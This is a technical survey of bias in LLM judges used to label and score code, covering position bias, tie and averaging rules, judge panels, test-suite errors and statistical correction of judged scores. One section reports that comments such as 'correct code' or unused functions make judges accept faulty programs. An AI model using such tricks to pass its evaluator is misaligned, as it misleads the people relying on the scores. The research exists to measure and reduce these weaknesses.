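Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *MultiTurnRoute* because they retrained their routers. They wanted labels for five models at every turn of a conversation, so they had a judge score each answer separately from 1 to 10, which takes fewer calls than comparing every pair. They trained three router designs on scores from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and tested them with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, then swapped the judges and repeated both steps. The designs ranked in the same order both times, matching the original result.

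The best design's advantage therefore doesn't seem to depend on one judge's preferences. But all three designs learned from the same labels in each test, so the results don't measure how much accuracy any of them lost to label errors. The conversations came from WildChat, where only 6.7% of conversations are about coding.

Neither study varied the order of answers, since both scored each answer on its own. A direct test for code would start with pairs of programs, one from a cheap model and one from a strong model, with known test results. One judge would label the pairs three times, once with the strong model's program always first, once with it always second, and once in random order. A copy of the same router would then train on each set of labels and choose a model for each new problem. Testing the chosen models' programs would measure how much the order of answers changed the cost and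 the number of problems solved.

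## Which remedies reduce the noise, and what do they cost?

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls and removes the advantage an answer gets from always being in the same position. If the judge's probabilities are available, averaging them over the two orders can also produce the correct verdict for some pairs where swapping the answers changes the judge's choice, without further calls. Neither method helps on pairs that the judge gets wrong in both orders. Running the programs can catch those errors, but tests also mislabel some correct code.

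### Four ways to handle a flip

Suppose models P and Q each write a program for 100 tasks, and a judge compares every pair in both orders.

| Tasks | Pairs | P wins in both orders | Q wins in both orders | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 42 | 18 | 0 |
| Hard | 40 | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Assume that the judge is right whenever its two verdicts agree, and that P has the better program in 8 of the 20 flipped pairs. P's true win rate is then 58%. A script could record these verdicts in four ways:

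| Rule | Judge calls | P's win rate | Labels | Share of labels from hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per pair, random order | 100 | 60% on average | 100, about 10 of them wrong | 40% |
| Both orders, averaged | 200 | 60% | 80 correct, 20 halfway between P and Q | 40% |
| Both orders, flips as ties | 200 | 60% | 80 correct, 20 ties | 40% |
| Both orders, flips discarded | 200 | 62.5% | 80 correct | 25% |

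Random order costs half as much as the other rules. But 20 of the verdicts depend on the order of the answers, so randomizing the order makes those verdicts random too, and P could fall anywhere from about 56% to 64% in a single run. With random order, there is also no way to identify the doubtful labels.

Averaging and the tie rule give the same win rate here because both count a flip as half a win for each model. They differ only if the judge also reports how strongly it prefers an answer.

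Discarding pairs whose verdict flips when the answers are swapped leaves the cleanest labels but changes the sample. Hard tasks fall from 40% of the pairs to 25%, and P's lead over Q grows from the true 16 points to 25, because P does better on easy tasks. If P did better on hard tasks, its lead would shrink. Different judges also flip on different pairs, so their win rates would no longer cover the same tasks.

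Random order makes most sense when the bias is small and there are many comparisons. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked five answers at once, and a script drew a new random order for every call. Over 15,000 rankings, judges ranked the answer in a given position first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with 20% if position had no effect. Five answers have 120 possible orders, so testing every order would have been impractical.

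### What the tie rule gains

The tie rule, which has the judge grade both orders and counts disagreements as ties, has been the standard remedy since 2023, but its measured benefit depends on how the study scores ties. Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, compared nine strategies for reducing bias, including a plain prompt, on five judges from 2024 and 2025. The table shows how often three of the strategies matched the reference verdict on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The "combined" strategy uses the tie rule with a prompt that requires step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria.

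| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, tie rule | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, tie rule | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 53.5% |
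| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |

On MT-Bench, the tie rule raised agreement by 0.7 to 4.7 points, and only the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash was clearly larger than chance. On LLMBar, the rule lowered every judge's score, so Soumik advises against using it on similar data.

Most of the loss on LLMBar probably comes from how ties are scored. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so a tie always counts as an error, whereas a judge that answers once gets about half of the pairs where its verdict depends on the order right by luck. GPT-4o's 11-point drop is about what we would expect if 22% of its verdicts became ties. If a tie earned half a point, the score would equal the judge's average accuracy over the two orders, and most of the drop would disappear. The advice is therefore sound for a script that has to pick one program, but not for a benchmark that counts a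 tie as half a win.

A better prompt sometimes helped more than a second call. With the tie rule alone, 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts on MT-Bench were ties. The combined prompt cut the share of ties to 12.5% and raised agreement by nearly 11 points while still using two calls, though each call produces more text. On LLMBar, asking Claude to reason step by step in a single call raised its score from 74% to 87%, higher than either two-call strategy.

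### Averaging probabilities before choosing a winner

When a judge's verdict flips, it may be much more confident in one order than in the other. Suppose a judge compares the two leap-year functions and gives the correct one, X, a 95% chance of being better when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The judge picks X in the first order and the other function in the second, so the tie rule records a tie. Averaging the two probabilities before choosing a winner gives X 67.5%, so X wins.

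The earlier model of close calls explains why this can work. The judge prefers X with strength d, and the first slot adds a preference of strength s. If σ is the S-shaped function that turns a strength into a probability, X gets σ(d + s) when it comes first and σ(d − s) when it comes second. The average exceeds one half when

σ(d + s) > 1 − σ(d − s) = σ(s − d)

Since σ is increasing, this holds exactly when d + s > s − d, which means d > 0. Averaging therefore picks the answer the judge would prefer without position bias, however strong that bias is. The argument assumes that the first slot adds the same strength in both orders, which may not be true of real judges.

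Wang and colleagues' study of verdict probabilities compared the two methods on the same pairs of calls. The table shows accuracy when the judges gave a brief explanation first, with ties counted as half a point.

| Judge and prompt | RewardBench, verdicts combined | RewardBench, probabilities averaged | MT-Bench, verdicts combined | MT-Bench, probabilities averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ties allowed | 56.7% | 73.1% | 57.5% | 78.1% |
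| Llama-3.1-8B, must pick a winner | 68.9% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o, must pick a winner | 88.4% | 88.6% | 86.3% | 87.3% |

The 16-point gain in the first row makes the method look better than it is, because forbidding ties alone raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench to 68.9%, and averaging then added about 5 points. GPT-4o gained little overall, though its accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which include programming, rose from 91.4% to 93.0%.

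Averaging can also make a bad judge worse. Prometheus-2-7B fell from 43.0% to 33.4% on MT-Bench when it answered without an explanation. If a judge usually favors the wrong answer apart from its position bias, removing that bias makes it choose the wrong answer more reliably.

For training data, it may be better to store the average probability than the winner. In the first row of the table, picking a winner after averaging raised accuracy but also raised the squared error on RewardBench from 0.240 to 0.265, because a confident wrong label adds more squared error than a tie. Storing the average probability instead gave an error of 0.222. This method needs no more calls than the tie rule, but it requires a provider that releases the probabilities and a judge that doesn't reason at length first.

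### More orders and more repeats

Two answers have only two orders, so once the judge has seen both, further calls can only reduce chance variation. Repeating calls in the same order can make the result worse. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the correct program comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second. With the correct program second, a majority vote over five calls is right only 16% of the time, because the judge is wrong on most calls in that order. Splitting the calls evenly between the orders avoids this, since the judge is then right on 60% of calls overall.

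Even sampling many verdicts per pair may add little accuracy on code. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges from two Llama models. They showed each pair of answers in one random order and took a majority vote over 32 sampled verdicts. On pairs of answers to programming problems, the vote raised accuracy from 53.1% to 54.6% for the 8-billion-parameter judge and from 66.0% to 66.5% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge gained more on mathematics, from 70.0% to 76.6%.

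Extra orders are more useful when the prompt contains a longer list, such as the score options in a rubric. Xu and colleagues averaged scores over up to ten orders of the options and measured how closely the averages matched human ratings. For judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the total gain and five gave about 85%. Random orders worked about as well as a balanced set. Three orders take three calls per answer, or six for a pair of programs.

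The improvement came partly from changing the order, not just from making more calls. Ten balanced orders matched human ratings better than ten runs in the usual order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and were never detectably worse. The gain was largest for strongly biased judges. The correlation with human ratings rose by about 0.08 for GPT-OSS-20B and by about 0.02 for GPT-OSS-120B. These tests used stories and news summaries, so the same number of orders may not be enough for code.

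### Panels of judges

A panel takes a majority vote among several different models. If three judges are each right on 80% of pairs and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 89.6%, but this falls to 80% if all three favour the answer shown first and fail on the same close pairs. A three-judge panel needs three calls per pair to grade one order and six to grade both.

*DIAL* (2026) tested a panel of judges by adding artificial ones that picked the first answer 90% of the time regardless of content. Methods that ignored the order of the answers got worse as more of these judges were added, but a method that estimated each judge's position bias stayed stable, even when the panel had seen few pairs in both orders. The script therefore needs to record which order each judge saw so that a statistical model can correct for it.

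A mixed panel of judges can help if its members lean in opposite directions, as the real judges in *DIAL* did. But adding judges can also amplify a bias, as more perspectives sometimes did in a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues that Soumik cites.

### Spending more only on doubtful pairs

Most pairs are easy, so a script can save money by using a strong, expensive judge only on the doubtful ones. Suppose a call to a cheap judge costs 1 unit and a call to a strong judge costs 10. Judging every pair in both orders with the strong judge costs 20 units per pair. If the cheap judge grades every pair in both orders and the strong judge regrades, also in both orders, only the 20% whose verdicts flip, the average cost is 6 units per pair. However, pairs that the cheap judge gets wrong in both orders are not regraded, because their verdicts don't flip.

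Shaik and colleagues tried to avoid the second call as well, by using a judge's internal activations on the first call to predict whether its verdict would flip. Suppose 20% of pairs flip, and a predictor flags 40% of all pairs and catches four-fifths of the flips. The judge would then need an average of 1.4 calls per pair instead of 2, but 4% of all pairs would flip undetected. The method needs access to those activations, so it works only for open models or for the company that runs the judge.

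In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) replaced most judge calls with small scoring scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 candidate scripts, each of which scores one answer at a time. The system kept the most accurate scripts, combined their votes and sent pairs without a clear winner to a language model. On five sets of general preference data, fewer than 20 scripts matched the reference labels on 78.1% of pairs, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. With the small open model OLMo-2-7B judging the unclear pairs, the system was 5 points more accurate than that model alone and judged 2.9 times as many pairs per second.

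The scripts score one answer at a time, so order can't affect them, but the doubtful pairs that reach the language model still need to be judged in both orders. The scripts measure features of the text, such as how well sentences stay on topic, and similar scripts would probably fail to detect that a leap-year function lacks a condition.

Switching on the judge's reasoning is another way to use more computation on difficult pairs. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with reasoning on and off. Relative to the extra computation, reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, but it sometimes lowered accuracy on questions of knowledge and safety. They trained a router to switch reasoning on when it was worth the extra computation. The router would probably save less computation on a coding benchmark than on mixed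 data, because reasoning helps with so many coding pairs.

### Training judges to be consistent

Developers who train their own judge can show it each pair in both orders, or reward it only when it is right in both. Whitehouse and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using 22,000 artificial pairs. The table shows the results on PPE Correctness, a set of about 12,700 pairs with known right answers in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

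| Training | Right in both orders | Flips | Wrong in both orders | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 44.1% | 25.7% | 54.4% |
| One random order per pair | 38.3% | 36.7% | 25.0% | 58.0% |
| Both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 58.8% |
| Both orders, with a reward only if right in both | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 58.3% |

Training on both orders didn't reduce flips any more than training on one random order did. The stricter reward cut flips by 8 points, but only about 5 became correct verdicts, and the other 3 became consistent errors. Average accuracy stayed almost the same. A benchmark that counts a flip as half a win would therefore be barely more accurate with this judge, although the judge's individual verdicts would depend less on order.

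Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that scores one answer at a time. It gave the correct answer the higher score in 53.8% of pairs and tied on 9.4%. They conclude that it outperforms the pairwise judge, which was right in both orders on 43.9% of pairs. That comparison gives no credit for flips or ties. If a tie earns half a point, the single-answer judge scores 58.5%, about the same as the pairwise judge's average accuracy.

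*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Rubric-ARM, a judge trained with answers in random order, changed little when the order changed. The accuracy of another judge, RRM-7B, changed by 46.2 points on a set of instruction-following pairs, so its verdict must have flipped on at least 46% of them. Rubric-ARM's stable accuracy doesn't prove that its individual verdicts are stable, because flips from right to wrong could cancel out flips from wrong to right.

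These methods add no calls after training. But they require a model that the developer can train, and even the best pairwise judge in the table changed its verdict on more than a quarter of pairs when the answers were swapped. A script would still need verdicts from both orders to find those pairs.

### Judges that are consistent and wrong

Combining both orders makes a judge consistent but not necessarily right. Li, Peng and Xu (2026), in *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging*, did this for every pair, so swapping the answers could not change the final choice. On 246 hard pairs from JudgeBench, some about code, Qwen3-8B was right on only 58.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B was right on 49.6%, which is no better than guessing.

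Li, Peng and Xu then had Qwen solve each problem before seeing either answer, and check each answer separately against its own solution. This took three calls per pair and raised accuracy to 70.7%. Accuracy was already 66.7% when the judge was asked to reason through the comparison, a difference small enough to be chance. The main risk is that an error in the judge's solution will make a correct program look wrong.

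Their full system chooses among several ways of combining nine judging methods. Some of its results are hard to believe, such as 99.7% accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of human preferences, where people often disagree. They also report that at least one method was right on about 95% of the JudgeBench pairs. With nine independent random guesses, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time, so this result is weak evidence for their claim that the correct verdicts are already available.

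Swapping also doesn't remove biases toward features of the answers themselves, such as formatting. Soumik gave the five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown (with headings, lists and so on) and the other in plain prose. Style bias is the share of verdicts for the Markdown version minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Judging both orders changed these figures by no more than 0.06. Two people preferred the Markdown version in only 57% of a sample of 30 pairs, so better readability probably doesn't explain most of the judges' preference.

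Soumik's claim that position bias is negligible in current models is too strong. The same study measured a bias of at most 0.04 for every judge, but it used 50 pairs of identical answers, on which the judges could declare a tie, and its measure lets preferences for the first and second slots cancel out. Feng and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller relative of one of Soumik's judges, gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of 1,120 pairs of different answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 also strongly favoured the second slot in the *BayesJudge* tests. Still, Soumik's comparison shows that order is not always the main problem, so a team could remove most flips and still have a larger bias.

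Giving both answers the same formatting before judging adds no calls and should remove much of the style bias. Asking Claude to reason step by step reduced its style bias from 0.68 to 0.49. Soumik didn't test code blocks or differences in coding style, so the size of this bias on patches is unknown.

### Superficial changes to code

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested how irrelevant features of code affect LLM judges. They collected 200 correct and 200 faulty solutions to beginner programming contests in each of five languages, then changed them without affecting what the programs do. Six judges from 2024 and early 2025 graded the programs one at a time as correct or incorrect. The table shows how often two of these judges accepted Python programs as correct.

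| Change to the program | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, faulty programs | Llama-3.1-70B, correct programs | Llama-3.1-70B, faulty programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 49.0% | 16.5% |
| Add the comment "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 83.3% | 41.9% |
| Replace variable names with 24 random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% | 50.0% | 18.1% |
| Add a comment by a supposed beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 49.5% | 15.1% |
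| Add comments describing the wrong task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 24.5% | 7.0% |

Llama accepted faulty programs that contained the comment "correct code" almost as often as correct programs that did not (42% against 49%). Swapping the order would not reveal this bias, because the comment moves with the program.

Unused code also influenced the judges. When Moon and colleagues added eight unused functions to each faulty Python program, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of the programs, up from 37%. Adding a single unused function did not shift the judges consistently in either direction.

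A script could remove comments and unused functions from both programs before judging, without adding any calls to the judge. That makes sense if the judge only has to decide whether the code works. If it also has to assess readability, it needs to see the comments and the original names.

Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before giving its verdict. The average effect of the changes on faulty programs fell by about half, from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but the effect on correct programs fell only from 5.2 to 4.2. On unchanged programs, the judge's accuracy dropped from 71.6% to 66.8%, mainly because it rejected more correct ones. Writing tests adds text to the same call but doesn't provide the evidence that running them would.

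### Running the tests

Running both programs on the same tests takes no judge calls, and answer order, comments and variable names can't affect the result. But someone has to write the tests and maintain the environments to run them.

Tests can still produce wrong labels. In OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, 35.5% of the reviewed tasks had tests that only accepted a particular implementation, and another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One task came from a change that fixed three bugs in the Python mathematics library SymPy. The description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three, so models often failed even though they had made the requested fix. The audit covered 27.6% of the benchmark and found faults in 59.4% of those tasks, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty.

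METR found fewer errors of this kind. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches for 27 SWE-bench issues, and the tests had wrongly rejected valid patches for only one issue. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 19%, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after its second audit. Software engineers judged 34.1% of the 731 public tasks broken, while AI agents supervised by humans judged 27.4% broken. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task that requires a wrong answer. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so a check for "is not one of" should return true. The test expects false because it was copied from a version of the project that still had the bug.

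Errors in tests can favour one model, just as a fixed answer order can. One SWE-bench Verified task requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled from its training that Django, the project being fixed, had added this parameter in version 4.1. A model without that information could write a valid fix and still fail the tests.

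A script can run the tests first and call the judge only when both programs pass. If the tests settle half of the pairs, judging the rest in both orders takes no more judge calls than judging every pair once. The second call is most useful for these remaining pairs, because the two programs are likely to be close in quality.

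## How should judged scores be corrected and reported?

A team that can't test every program can often test a sample. Running the judge on the same sample shows how often it passes incorrect programs and fails correct ones, and the team can use those error rates to correct the score for the whole benchmark. The correction works only on averages, and it widens the margin of error. It can also make a comparison between two models less accurate if the judge is more accurate on one model's code than on the other's.

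### From error rates to a corrected score

Suppose a judge grades programs one at a time. It accepts a correct program with probability s and rejects a faulty one with probability t. If a share θ of a model's programs are correct, the judge accepts a share

p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − t)

The first term counts the correct programs it accepts, and the second counts the faulty ones it accepts by mistake. Solving for θ gives

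θ = (p + t − 1)/(s + t − 1)

With s = 0.85, t = 0.75 and an observed pass rate of 60%, the true rate is 0.35/0.60, or 58.3%. The correction is small because the two kinds of error almost cancel at this rate. They cancel exactly at 62.5%, and the correction grows with distance from that point. An observed 80% becomes 91.7% and an observed 40% becomes 25%, so an observed gap of 40 points between two models corresponds to a true gap of 67 points.

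The formula comes from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

It also works for pairwise grading. Let θ be the share of tasks on which model P has the better program, s the probability that the judge picks P when P is better, and t the probability that it picks the rival when the rival is better. The invented judge used earlier to define the flip rate was right 85% of the time when the correct answer came first and 75% when it came second. If P's true win rate is 58.3%, that judge gives these results:

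| Position of P's program | s | t | Recorded win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 85% | 75% | 60% | 58.3% |
| Always second | 75% | 85% | 50% | 58.3% |
| First on a random half | 80% | 80% | 55% | 58.3% |

The correction removes the advantage of a fixed slot, but only if the team measured s and t with the answers in the same arrangement. Applying the random-order rates to the first row would give 66.7%.

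Correcting an average doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong. In the earlier routing example, a script that always put the strong model first produced 440 "strong" labels for 1,000 queries. The judge correctly labeled every query that needed the strong model (s = 1) and 80% of the others (t = 0.8). The formula therefore recovers the true total of 300, but the router would still train on 140 wrong labels.

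The correction becomes unstable when s + t − 1 is small, because the formula divides by it. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports how 14 models judged feedback on students' programs. Overall, they accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so s + t − 1 is only about 0.2. These judges would accept about 75% of a set of feedback that was all wrong, and 96% of a set that was all right. Correction therefore turns a one-point error in the raw score into an error of nearly five points. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%, so its s + t − 1 is 0.37.

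### How wide is the interval?

Teams estimate s and t from a limited sample, and this adds uncertainty to the corrected score. If n is the number of judged programs, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and faulty programs in the checked sample, the variance given by Lee and colleagues is

[p(1 − p)/n + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²t(1 − t)/m₀] / (s + t − 1)²

The three terms in the numerator are the uncertainty in p, s and t. For the worked example, with 1,000 judged programs, the 95% margins are:

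| Method | Programs checked with tests | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 0 | ±3.0, around the wrong value |
| Corrected, with s and t known exactly | none needed | ±5.1 |
| Corrected, with s and t estimated | 100 correct, 100 faulty | ±10.3 |
| Tests alone, no judge | 200 at random | ±6.8 |

Judging more programs would barely narrow the third margin. Even with an unlimited number, it would be ±9.0 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from s and t.

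In this example, the team would do better to ignore the judge and report the pass rate of 200 randomly chosen programs, because the correction uses the checked programs only to learn the judge's error rates and ignores the share that passed. Lee and colleagues calculate that if s and t are equal, both must exceed about 85% before a corrected score can have a smaller variance than an estimate from the same number of direct checks, even with unlimited judging. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of general instructions.

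In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the wider, corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The simulated judge had s = 0.9 and t = 0.7, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 checked ones. An interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the errors happened to cancel.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, measures the judge's average error on a random sample of the programs and subtracts it from the judge's score on the full set. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of 1,000 programs. In a random sample of 200, the judge accepts 61%, but only 59% pass when the team tests them. The judge overstated the pass rate by 2 points in the sample, so the estimate for the full set is 60 − 2 = 58%.

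A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = tested pass rate + λ × (judge's rate on all programs − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the 58% above, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. PPI++ uses the value that minimizes the variance, so a weak judge gets a weight close to zero and does little harm. With the error rates in the worked example, the best weight is about 0.5 and the margin is ±5.7 points. Tests alone give ±6.8, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts narrow the margin by only about one point.

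Prediction-powered inference needs a sample with the same pass rate as the full set. If the team chose 100 correct and 100 faulty programs for the sample, the judge would accept 55% of them when 50% were correct. Subtracting that 5-point difference from the judge's score on the full set would give 55% instead of 58.3%. The error-rate formula would still give the right answer, because s and t don't depend on how many correct programs the sample contains. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer this formula, since teams often collect a checked set once and reuse it on new answers.

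For code, both methods could rely on error rates that are too low for tasks without tests. The programs that a team can check are usually those whose tasks have good tests, and such tasks may also be more clearly specified and easier to judge. Asking maintainers to review a random sample of the untested tasks would avoid this problem but take much more work.

### Does the judge err equally on every model's code?

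Checking a new sample for every model is expensive, so it is tempting to measure s and t once and apply them to all. That is valid only if the judge makes the same errors on every model's code, and CodeJudgeBench gives a reason to doubt it. Jiang and colleagues broke down accuracy on code generation by the model that wrote the programs. Both programs in each pair had the same author. These are the results for four of the judges when they saw the code, with its comments, but no surrounding text:

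| Judge | Pairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Pairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.46% | 82.79% | 72.85% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 87.38% | 77.56% | 68.95% |
| QwQ-32B | 88.15% | 72.33% | 61.33% |
| Skywork Critic 70B | 57.69% | 62.56% | 57.03% |

Eleven of the 12 judges in this comparison were at least 12 points more accurate on Claude's pairs than on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The exception, Skywork Critic, was not much better than guessing on either.

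Harder pairs probably explain much of the gap. The benchmark includes a problem for a given model only if that model sometimes solved it and sometimes failed, so a strong model's pairs tend to come from harder problems. The benchmark classes 53% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's pairs as hard, compared with 22% of Claude's. If Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judge, had its usual accuracy at each level of difficulty, it would score about 88% on Claude's pairs and 78% on its own. This predicts a gap of 11 points, a little over half of the 17.6 observed.

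The calculation can't show whether authorship or difficulty explains the gap, because the difficulty labels are based on the judges' success. If something about Gemini's coding style misled the strongest judges, the benchmark would class those pairs as hard, and an effect of authorship would look like one of difficulty. Comments aren't the cause, since removing them left the gap at 18 points. A better test would compare judges only on problems for which both authors wrote one correct and one faulty program.

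A correction can go wrong whichever explanation is right. Suppose two models each solve 70% of tasks, and a judge grades their programs one at a time. Using the accuracies above, let s and t both be 90.46% for the first model and 72.85% for the second.

| | First model | Second model | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| Raw judge score | 66.2% | 59.1% | 7.0 points |
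| Corrected with the average of the two accuracies | 75.6% | 64.4% | 11.1 points |
| Corrected separately | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |

The shared correction makes the false gap bigger. If both models solved only 30% of tasks, the false gap would be just as large but favour the second model.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to mathematics and biology questions. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

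| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Shared correction | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Separate corrections | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

Gemma was better than Qwen in biology, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (s + t − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen). PPI++ picked the better model, although its interval also missed the true difference.

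Fiedler recommends checking whether s + t − 1 differs between models. In biology, this check would have given a clear warning. In mathematics, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still put Qwen clearly ahead when Gemma was actually ahead by 0.3 points. A shared correction can therefore still rank two close models wrongly when they pass the check.

None of this shows that judges favour their own code. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less accurate on pairs it had written, but it wrote both programs in each pair, so it couldn't have favoured its own over another model's. A judge may also score its own answers higher because they are better, as *Play Favorites* (2025) points out. Comparing its scores with a human's doesn't show whether it is biased, because either the judge or the human may be more lenient with all answers.

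### Separating preference from position bias

The methods so far treat the judge's errors as fixed rates. *BayesJudge*, from October 2026, instead models the sources of disagreement. It jointly estimates which answer in each pair is better, how likely a tie is, how each human rater tends to err, and how strongly each LLM judge favours one slot over the other. For each pair, it gives the probability that each answer wins and the probability of a tie.

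It treats order much as the earlier model of close calls does, with θ now standing for the judge's preference for answer X in one pair and β for its bias towards the first slot. The log-odds of a verdict are the logarithm of the probability that X wins divided by the probability that the other answer wins. In the model they are

- 2θ + 2β when X comes first
- 2θ − 2β when X comes second

Adding the log-odds from the two orders and dividing by 4 gives θ. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 4 gives β. The earlier judge gave the correct leap-year function a 95% chance when it came first and 40% when it came second. Those log-odds are 2.94 and −0.41, so θ is 0.63 and β is 0.84. Without the bias, the log-odds would be 2θ, or about 1.27, which is a 78% chance for the correct function.

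With only the first order, the judge's 95% could come from a strong preference alone, a strong bias alone, or any mixture of the two. More pairs wouldn't separate them if the same model always came first, so *BayesJudge* needs paired swaps. In practice the judges return letters instead of probabilities, so the method has to estimate β from many swapped pairs.

Its evidence for the value of swaps comes from a simulation. The experimenters generated 1,000 comparisons with two simulated human raters and two simulated judges, one of them biased towards the first slot. With both orders, the estimated bias settled at 0.01 for the fair judge and 1.40 for the biased one, which matched how they had built the judges. With only one order, the estimate stayed clearly wrong. In the simulation, ignoring position bias harmed predictions of new verdicts about 20 times as much as ignoring human error. That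 ratio depends on how much bias the experimenters put in, so it is weak evidence about real judges.

A proof, followed by simulations, shows that if raters must always pick a winner, no amount of data can show how often two answers are equally good. For patches that differ only in style, a 50–50 split in forced choices could mean that the patches are equivalent or that raters strongly disagree.

The main test on real data used news summaries, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The experimenters estimated one rater's habits from some pairs, then predicted that rater's hidden labels on the test pairs. For experts, the full model, which used both the LLM's verdicts and the other humans', was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 59.5% using only the LLM's verdicts and 43.7% using only the other humans'. For crowdworkers, adding the LLM's verdicts lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 42.3%. Which model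 is better therefore depends on whose opinion counts as correct. For code, that might mean choosing between maintainers and casual users.

*BayesJudge* also assumes that each judge has one fixed position bias. Since a judge's bias can differ between kinds of task, a mixed benchmark would need a separate estimate for each kind. The method has not been tested on code or on routing labels. *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a related method, Bayesian regression, which can include other influences on a grade.

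### Two verdicts on one task

Judging 500 tasks in both orders gives 1,000 verdicts, but the two verdicts on each task are not independent. If P's program is much better on some task, P will probably win in both orders, so the second verdict adds little information. A script that treats all 1,000 verdicts as independent will report a confidence interval that is too narrow.

If the two verdicts on a task have correlation ρ, the true standard error is √(1 + ρ) times the naive one, which treats the verdicts as independent. With ρ = 0.5, this factor is √1.5 ≈ 1.22, so the true standard error is about 22% larger.

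For two evenly matched models and a judge that can't declare ties, ρ is 1 minus twice the flip rate. A correlation of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a flip rate of 25%. The naive error is furthest off for the best judges:

| Flip rate | Correlation between orders | True error compared with naive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 41% larger |
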